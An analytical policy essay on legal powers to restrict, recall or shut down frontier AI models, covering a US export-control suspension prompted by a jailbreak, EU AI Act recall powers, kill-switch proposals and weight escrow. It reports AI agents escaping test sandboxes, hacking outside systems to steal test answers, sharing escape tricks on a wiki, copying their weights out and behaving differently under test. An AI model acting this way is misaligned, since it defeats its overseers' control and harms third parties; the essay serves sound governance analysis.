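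The order did not apply to American citizens, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no way to apply the rule immediately, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. An AI company typically knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, none of which proves citizenship. A French engineer living in Chicago may have an American bank card, and a business customer may not know the nationality of everyone who uses its software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls to check users' nationality.

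Kahn (2026) reported the same night that the department had used national security export controls. Anthropic did not name a specific provision in its statement, but the usual basis would be the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department require a licence to export sensitive technology. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. The order probably covered foreigners living in the United States because the department treats releasing controlled technology or source code to them as an export to their home countries.

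Anthropic could have challenged this legal basis, since people who use Fable receive answers rather than the model's weights. The department had previously advised that selling foreigners access to computing services is generally not an export, and members of Congress have proposed a Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use. But a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so Anthropic would have had to argue that the order was unconstitutional or clearly beyond the department's powers. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, at a valuation of more than $900 billion (Fortune, 2026), so a long lawsuit against the government would have been awkward.

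### The jailbreak

The letter cited national security but contained no details. Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, a method of getting round Fable's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak.

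Much of the dispute depends on how much a jailbreak unlocks. A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, whereas a narrow one produces some information in particular circumstances. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards before its release, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, and argued that if the government withdrew models over them, practically no developer could release a new one.

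Part of the case for the order comes from the same statement, in which Anthropic wrote that somebody would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. If somebody found one for a model that is unusually good at hacking, criminals could break into many systems before officials finished a hearing. Describing the method in public would also help the criminals. A temporary suspension costs money, but nobody can take back stolen data. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though only under a law with a transparent and fair procedure.

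These arguments justify acting fast and keeping the method from the public, but they don't explain why the department kept the details from Anthropic, which had to fix the problem, or why the order focused on nationality. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a Canadian hospital lost the model. The order stopped American criminals only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. The order looks excessive on the public evidence, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the risk, and officials may have known about something worse.

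European critics were more concerned about their dependence on American decisions. A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners and that the Commission was examining the consequences for European users (Euronews, 2026). CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued that the episode showed the United States could cut off access overnight with "absolutely no European say at all".

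### How access returned

Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials, who said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns. By 27 June, Lutnick had written to the company that it had made "significant progress" and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 returned the next day on the platforms Anthropic controls, including its API. Customers had been without it for 19 days.

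The terms are only partly public. Paubox reports that Anthropic added new guardrails and classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs) to block jailbreaks. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but he did not define the word. On the day the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed, especially about foreigners' access.

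Fable returned worldwide, so foreigners evidently regained access. This suggests that the government cared mainly about the safeguards, and that an order to improve them by a deadline might have been enough. The new classifiers are weak evidence that the original concern was sound, because a company losing money every day would probably add them even if they were unnecessary.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI initially released the model only to a small group of approved customers. The reports describe a request, not an order, but OpenAI would have been reluctant to refuse, having just seen Anthropic lose two products in one evening. Axios called the resulting system "ad hoc".

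### Article 93 step by step

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission "request" measures from the provider of a general-purpose model where they are "necessary and appropriate". If the provider has broken its basic duties under Articles 53 and 54, such as keeping technical documentation, publishing a summary of the training data or appointing an EU representative, the Commission can request that it comply.

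The Commission can also request that the provider reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an unofficial copy of the law, defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models and able to spread widely. They must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its foreseeable effects on things like health, security or fundamental rights. A model that lets amateurs break into hospitals' computers would probably qualify.

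The third power is to request that the provider restrict supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The only condition in the text is that the request be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could argue that it may request withdrawal without evaluating the model first. A provider would reply that EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission must try a milder measure or show that one would fail. The provider would probably win unless the danger was urgent. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation of July 2026 lets the Commission act on a prima facie finding.

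Before requesting anything, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. During this dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer binding commitments, for example to test its agents only on computers with no internet connection and to report every escape within a day. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by offering commitments, without a finding that they broke the law. The public may therefore never learn whether there was a violation.

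Providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, according to a recital quoted by Springlex. Under Article 18, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

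A provider that ignores a request risks a fine under Article 101, but the Commission cannot switch off the servers itself. Suppose a provider earns a fifth of its worldwide revenue in the EU, all of it from one model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover. As a share of the provider's yearly EU revenue, that is:

3% ÷ 20% = 15%, or about 55 days of sales.

If the provider expected the withdrawal to last longer than that, it would lose less money by refusing and paying a single fine. But the Commission could presumably fine it again if it kept refusing, and banks and governments would hesitate to buy from a company that openly defied the regulator.

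### OpenAI's agents and the threat of recall

At the Commission's press briefing on 11 September 2026, a journalist asked about a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said the Commission could evaluate models and demand that providers reduce risks, and "in extreme cases" could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. KIberblick, which reproduces his remarks from the news agency AFP, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier announced no measures against any model.

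A week earlier, researchers had revealed that thousands of OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, in the spring. The agents left about 18,000 messages there, exchanging answers to test questions and tricks for getting out of their test environments, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. OpenAI eventually sent the Commission an incident report, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that Regnier would not say when. The date matters because the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

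In July, OpenAI had confirmed a more serious incident. Two of its models exploited an unpatched software flaw to break out of a secure test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face's production systems. The Next Web reports that they were trying to steal the answers to their own test.

On the day of the briefing, researchers also published details of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out in May on RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the attack but that OpenAI had not filed a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI may not have been required to file one, because the Act is vague about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues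 that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The German news agency dpa reported on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had since demanded information from both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Several civil society organisations urged EU leaders to back the full range of measures, up to removal from the market.

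In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. A formal investigation might not produce a quick result. Christoph points out that the Commission opened several cases against large platforms soon after the Digital Services Act began to apply to them, and none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year.

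The companies also have a legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. That argument is stronger if the company was already selling the escaped model, because its duties for that model had already begun.

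Even if the Commission wins this argument, recall would be an odd remedy. The agents escaped while OpenAI was testing them, not while European customers were using them. OpenAI could have withdrawn the models from the EU and still run the same tests with the same results. Binding commitments on how OpenAI isolates its agents would address the problem directly. The threat of recall could still help the Commission get those commitments, because OpenAI has a lot of European revenue to lose.

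### What a recall could reach

Article 3 of the AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure meant to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Withdrawal means stopping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. The Act defines both terms for systems, which are finished products, not for models. The Commission would probably apply the same definitions to models, but the effect of a recall depends on who has the weights.

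| How people use the model | What a recall could require | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| On the provider's website or through its API | Switching off access in the EU | The provider's weights, its internal use and its sales elsewhere |
| On a business customer's own machines | Ending the licence and having the customer delete its copy | Copies the customer missed or hid, and models others derived from it |
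| As a free download | Removing the download page and asking known users to stop | Every copy that people have already downloaded |

For a model that runs on the provider's servers, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same, because customers have no copy to return. The provider can block EU users by location and billing address, which is much easier than checking their citizenship. Some people would evade the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Companies that had built products on the model would lose access as quickly as ordinary users, so the Commission would probably allow a transition period unless the danger was immediate.

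The Commission can ask a Chinese company that publishes its weights for Europeans to recall a model, because the Act covers models that a provider supplies free of charge in the course of business. But Article 93 gives the Commission no power over people who have already downloaded the weights. CEPS uses DeepSeek as an example of this problem. The Act can oblige a provider to appoint an EU representative, but that representative has no control over files that users share with each other.

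A recall could require business customers to delete their copies of a model. Unlike a customer who returns a faulty heater, one who sends back a file still has the original on its disk, so the provider has to get the customer to delete it. A recall would not require the provider to delete its own weights, because it is meant to return a product to the provider rather than destroy it.

The Commission might instead treat deleting those weights as a way to reduce risk. If thieves had twice nearly stolen a dangerous model and the provider still couldn't secure it, the Commission could argue that only deletion would remove the risk. The provider would answer that legislators listed the severe measures and included none beyond recall, and that it could move the weights to a computer with no network connection. A court would probably side with the provider. Even if the Commission won, it could not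 make anyone erase weights held in California and would have to rely on fines.

### Restriction compared with deletion

| | US order of June 2026 | Article 93 | Deletion order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A few hours | Weeks or months, or less if urgent | Often years |
| Reasons given | National security, without details | Exact grounds | The violation, set out in a complaint or decision |
| Chance to respond | None before the order took effect, then negotiations | Normally at least ten working days, or afterwards if urgent | Settlement talks or a hearing, and usually an appeal |
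| Reach | Foreigners everywhere, including staff; in practice all customers | Supply in the EU | Every copy held by the company and others the order binds |
| Reversibility | The department lifted it after 18 days | The Commission can end it | None once the last copy is gone |

The American order was faster and reached further mainly because Anthropic is an American company, with its managers and offices in the United States. A letter from Washington could cut off users in Berlin, and the Commission could neither stop that nor order Anthropic to restore the service. The European procedure gives the company a much better chance to correct a mistake before it loses its customers. But no provider has gone through it yet, so it is not known how quickly the Commission would act in an emergency.

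The ability to reverse an order matters most when the evidence for it is weak. If a frontier model earns money for about six months before a better one replaces it, a 19-day restriction takes up roughly a tenth of that time. Anthropic and its customers could absorb that loss even if the government had misjudged the jailbreak. If the department had ordered deletion on the same evidence, Anthropic would have had to retrain both models, and the new classifiers would have come too late to prevent that.

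Restriction also gives a company less reason to cheat than deletion does. Anthropic would have gained nothing by hiding a copy of Fable, because the order let it keep the weights and it could hope to sell access again within weeks. The government could check compliance by trying to log in.

Restriction is less effective when the danger comes from the company's own use of the model. Within Anthropic, the American order excluded only foreign employees, so American employees could keep running both models. A European recall would not affect internal use. To prevent another escape like the one that hit Hugging Face, an authority would need either commitments on testing that it can inspect or the power to make the company stop running the model altogether. Such a power is closer to a court-ordered pause than to a recall.

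## Designing a power over future frontier models

California's and New York's laws on frontier models require developers to publish and report information, but neither law lets the state stop a model. In the second half of 2026, politicians in Sacramento and Washington proposed several ways to add that power. None had become law by early December.

### What SB 53 and RAISE require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

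California Assembly staff who analysed the bill in 2025, before its final amendments, called it "light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for these documents. A company can therefore comply by writing a weak framework and following it. If it breaks its own framework, it risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation but can keep running the model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and is now very similar, though it allows only 72 hours for incident reports and its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law does not.

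There is a good argument for starting this way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that regulating early may entrench bad policy, while regulating late may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. But an official who receives alarming evidence under either law has no direct way to act on it.

### The proposals of 2026

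California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. He gave officials until 16 November to advise on four changes: auditors inside the large developers, independent checks of companies' safety documents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider duty to report loss of control. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom vetoed a bill requiring a kill switch in 2024. The bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down.

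Anthropic replied on 15 October with a letter proposing that independent evaluators report risks to the state's attorney general, who could go to court if a catastrophe seemed likely soon. The judge could forbid the company to release the model, use it internally or develop it further, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's letter of 20 October backed shutdown controls and auditors inside companies, but not court orders to block models. Shutdown controls make it possible to switch a model off quickly, but a court order could compel a company that doesn't want to.

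California published its recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists state-set standards, independent checks throughout training and use, and powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours and demonstrate that they can shut down their models.

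Newsom leaves office in January. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom said on 1 December he would issue another order the following week to prepare agencies for bills that four lawmakers had drafted. Newsom wanted a special session so that the laws could take effect immediately, but the decision whether to call one will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised "real shutdown authority".

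Representatives Lieu and Moran announced a bill in July that would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

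Anthropic had also been circulating a federal bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

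| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies |
| Anthropic's federal draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold |
| Anthropic's letter to California | A court, at the attorney general's request | Near-term risk of catastrophic harm |
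| OpenAI's letter to California | The company | No court order to block a model |
| California's recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |
| SAFE AI Act outline | The federal government | Serious and immediate danger |

Congress could also override any law California enacts. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's draft would stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, though the company has promised to revise its wording on state laws. The SAFE AI Act would leave states free to go further.

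### Models that nobody outside has used

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act covers supplying a model to the European market, and the US order of June 2026 covered foreigners' access. Both would have little effect on a company that kept its model to itself. But some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal research institute LawAI, reports that 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and that OpenAI later admitted its agents had also broken into a nonpublic Australian government health portal.

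If the government can act only when a company releases a model, the company has a reason to delay the release and keep using the model internally. It might benefit from the delay, because its engineers could use the model to build the next one while competitors could not buy access. The advocacy group ARI and a coalition of other organisations told the Senate in September that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models (ARI 2026). They asked that models be examined before both internal and external deployment.

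SB 53 already requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Adding a power to stop that use would require defining it carefully, because testing a model is also using it, and a ban on all internal use would prevent the company from finding out what was wrong. A workable law would distinguish between isolated tests and giving the model real work on machines with a network connection. It would also have to cover unfinished models, since a checkpoint from halfway through training can already be good at hacking.

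### Triggers

The amount of computing used in training is the easiest trigger to apply, because the developer knows it in advance and has little room to dispute it. But it is only loosely related to danger, and a small model distilled from a large one could fall below the threshold. Newsom gave a similar reason for his 2024 veto, saying that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. In comments on California's 2025 policy report, LawAI recommended computing thresholds as a first filter, complemented by capability tests.

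A dangerous test result is much closer to what the public cares about, but it depends on who ran the test and how. An incident is better evidence still, but somebody may already have been hurt. Counting near misses would help. An updated version of the FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, would add penalties for them, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The last option is to act when a company breaks a duty, for instance by refusing to let an auditor in. Such a breach is easy to prove but may have nothing to do with danger.

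These options work best together. Computing power could determine which developers the law covers, and a test result or an incident could then justify a pause. A breach of duty would justify a fine, but it would justify a pause only if it made it impossible to tell whether the model was safe.

*Bureau of AI* criticizes phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" for requiring judgment without specifying any measurement. That is largely true, though no legislature can list every danger in advance. The law could include a few specific examples, such as a model that leaves a closed test environment without permission in two separate trials, and a general clause to cover other dangers.

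### A judge or an agency first

Anthropic's federal draft requires the Commerce Department to persuade a court before it can block a model. An independent judge makes abuse harder, and the developer gets a hearing. Courts can also act quickly. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a judge can halt work at an imminently dangerous workplace for up to five days without notifying the employer. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, seems to have had this comparison in mind.

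Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that factory accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take the model down first and argue about it later. American mine inspectors can already order everyone out of a dangerous mine immediately, and the operator can challenge the order afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court accepted immediate shutdown orders for surface coal mines without a prior hearing, partly because the operators could get a prompt review.

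Letting an agency stop a model on its own authority is closer to requiring a judge's order than it sounds, since a judge who acts within hours without hearing the company also stops the model before the company can respond. A sensible compromise would let an agency pause a model for about a week, after which the pause would lapse unless a judge confirmed it. The agency could then act in an emergency when no judge is available or able to follow the evidence, but officials could not keep a model offline for months on their own authority.

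Whoever decides will rely on the evaluators. Anthropic's draft gives evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk, and developers may pay them. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, so companies could choose the least demanding one. California's experts suggest licensing auditors and perhaps having officials assign them. This will take time, because Newsom's order gives officials until May 2027 just to publish the application criteria.

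### What the government has to prove

Hashim also criticises the burden of proof in Anthropic's draft. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it. Cimino answered that the power needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He also explained that the damage thresholds came from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses them to define which risks a company must plan for, which is much less drastic than a ban.

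The word "imminent" is also a problem, because a developer that has not set a release date could argue that the danger from releasing its model is not imminent.

A simple calculation shows why the standard matters. A pause is worth its cost if the chance of the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the size of that harm, exceeds the cost of the pause. Suppose a 30-day pause costs $100 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage:

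$100 million ÷ $1 billion = 10%.

The pause is worthwhile if the chance of the harm is above 10%, or above 0.5% if the possible damage is $20 billion. A court that required the government to prove that the harm was more likely than not would refuse both pauses unless the chance exceeded 50%.

A better rule would apply the ordinary standard of proof to facts instead of forecasts. The government would have to prove that the model did what the evaluator says it did, and then give reasonable grounds for thinking this could lead to serious harm. The standard could rise with the severity of the order, so that a judge would need more evidence for a six-month ban than for a week's pause, and much more for destroying the weights.

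### What an order could contain

An authority that can only shut a model down may hesitate to act, or may go further than necessary when it does. Anthropic told Newsom that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort, and favoured narrower steps such as turning off one agent or cutting off one customer's access.

| Measure | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off one agent or customer | One agent has escaped, or one customer is misusing the model | Other agents may behave the same way |
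| Limit computing | The company is running too many agents to supervise | A few hidden agents can still do damage |
| Pause release | The safeguards for customers are not ready | The company can keep using the model |
| Pause all use except isolated tests | The model evades control | The company may lose months of work |
| Seal the weights | Nobody expects a quick repair | Somebody could reopen them later |
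| Delete the weights | Even a sealed copy is too dangerous | Nobody can correct a mistake |

A law that caps computing should also limit the number of agents, because each running copy of a model can serve many agents at once. A cap of 200 chips, for example, would allow about three running copies of a model that needs 64 chips, like Kimi K3. California's experts want companies to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, and an authority would need that figure to set a sensible cap.

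Sealing, sometimes called escrow, means the company encrypts the weights and destroys every unencrypted copy. It then splits the key into three parts, any two of which are enough to decrypt the file. The developer, the regulator and a court could hold one each. The developer could not secretly restart the model, and the regulator would need the court's agreement to take it over the developer's objection. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing two terabytes of weights costs $40 a month, compared with the $200 million that retraining cost in the earlier hypothetical.

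Sealing also gives the company less reason than deletion does to hide a copy, since it may get the model back. A hidden copy would still be just as hard for inspectors to find. The best argument for deletion is that whoever controls two parts of the key can recover a sealed model. A future government might want the model because it is good at hacking, and a court might agree. Deletion prevents this, at least for the copies the order reaches. That could be reason enough to delete a model that can help design a biological weapon and has no comparable benefit.

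### Appeals

A company that appeals an order will want it suspended until the court decides. Suspension would protect the company from a long and mistaken ban, but it would also let a dangerous model run for as long as lawyers could prolong the case. The alternative is to keep the order in force and require the courts to decide quickly. A company may have only about six months to sell a model before a better one arrives, so an appeal that takes a year is almost worthless to it.

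Legislators could make an order expire on a fixed date unless the government applies again, so that delay hurts the government's case as well as the company's. They could also make the government compensate a company for an unfounded order. That would discourage careless use, but a small agency might then be too afraid of the cost to act in a real emergency. As a compromise, the government could pay only when officials acted in bad faith.

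The company's lawyers also need to see the evidence. In June, Anthropic had to respond to a security concern that the government had explained only verbally. If the details are secret, lawyers and engineers with security clearance should be able to read them.

### A model that fails before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks, and its engineers already use it for coding. An auditor gives it 200 tasks on a closed network. In six of them, or 3%, the model gets onto the internet and copies its weights to a rented server. The engineers give it 1,000 tasks a day, so at the same rate it would escape 30 times a day. Ordinary coding probably leads to fewer escapes than the test did, but nobody knows how many fewer.

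The auditor tells the company immediately and the regulator within 24 hours. The company then has until the end of day 2 to move the model to isolated machines. Many companies would agree to do this, and the regulator could make their promise binding, but this company calls the test unrealistic and refuses.

On day 3 the regulator issues an emergency order with written reasons and the test records. The order bans releasing the model, using it on any machine with a network connection, and training other models on its outputs. The company must list every copy within two days. It may keep testing the model on up to 200 isolated chips.

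The order will lapse on day 10 unless a judge confirms it. At a hearing on day 8, the company's expert shows that four of the six escapes, but not the other two, depended on a mistake in the test network. The judge confirms the ban on release until day 40 but lets the engineers use the model for coding on computers with no internet connection.

The company retrains the model and repairs its network controls. By day 30 a second auditor, whom the regulator has chosen, has run 2,000 new tasks without an escape. By the rule of thumb for tests with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as:

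3 ÷ 2,000 = 0.15%.

At 1,000 tasks a day, that would allow one or two escapes daily, so the regulator doesn't rely on the test alone. It lets the order expire on day 40, after the company accepts binding conditions to monitor every agent, report any escape within 24 hours and pass a shutdown drill every three months. The company releases the model on day 45, three days late.

If the second test had gone badly, the regulator would have asked the judge for a longer order before day 40. The company would have had to seal the weights, and a full trial would have followed within 90 days. Either side could have appealed within 14 days of the judgment, and the appeal court would have had 30 days to decide. After that, the judge would have reviewed the order every six months. The regulator could have asked for deletion only at a review, and only with clear and convincing evidence that sealing could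 not keep the weights safe.

### Objections to the power

A government could use such a power to punish a company it dislikes. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found little sign of a reasoned and transparent process behind the June order. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The risk also exists in California, where the attorney general is an elected politician and is already suing OpenAI over the agents' attacks.

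Refusing to create the power would not prevent abuse, because the government has already shown that it can improvise with export controls. A law that listed the grounds for an order, required written reasons and guaranteed a hearing before a judge within days would leave officials less freedom than they have now. It would do less to prevent threats, because a company that fears an order may comply after a phone call, without a judge ever learning of it. The law should therefore require officials to record informal requests to hold back a model and publish them after a few months.

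The power could also restrict speech. The Cato Institute warned that standards and audits in a different AI bill might push developers to suppress lawful content, and suggested limiting those requirements to a short list of catastrophic harms. An official should not be able to pause a chatbot because of political views in its answers, and legislators could easily adopt the same limit here.

Stopping a useful model also does harm. If the model is good at finding software flaws, a month's pause leaves some of those flaws unfixed for another month. Acting before release reduces the harm, because no hospital or business depends on the model yet. If the danger comes from misuse and not from the model escaping, the authority can also make exceptions for trusted users, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5 in June.

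The objection that a pause would help China catch up is harder to answer. If a Chinese rival is six months behind, a 30-day halt to all work on a model could use up a sixth of the lead, and several such halts could use up all of it. A pause on release alone would reduce the lead much less, since research continues. A dangerous model that escapes or gets stolen would probably help the rival more than a short delay would. The objection is serious for longer pauses, and LawAI proposes seeking an agreement with China on the pace of development, with trade restrictions as leverage. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also called for slowing down.

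Finally, the evidence will often be weak. Evaluators disagree, models may behave differently when they detect a test, and nobody has much experience predicting catastrophes. This is a strong argument against deletion and long bans, but a weaker one against a pause that expires after a week. The regulator should still publish how often later testing supported its pauses. If most turn out to be false alarms, judges will have good reason to demand more evidence for the next one.
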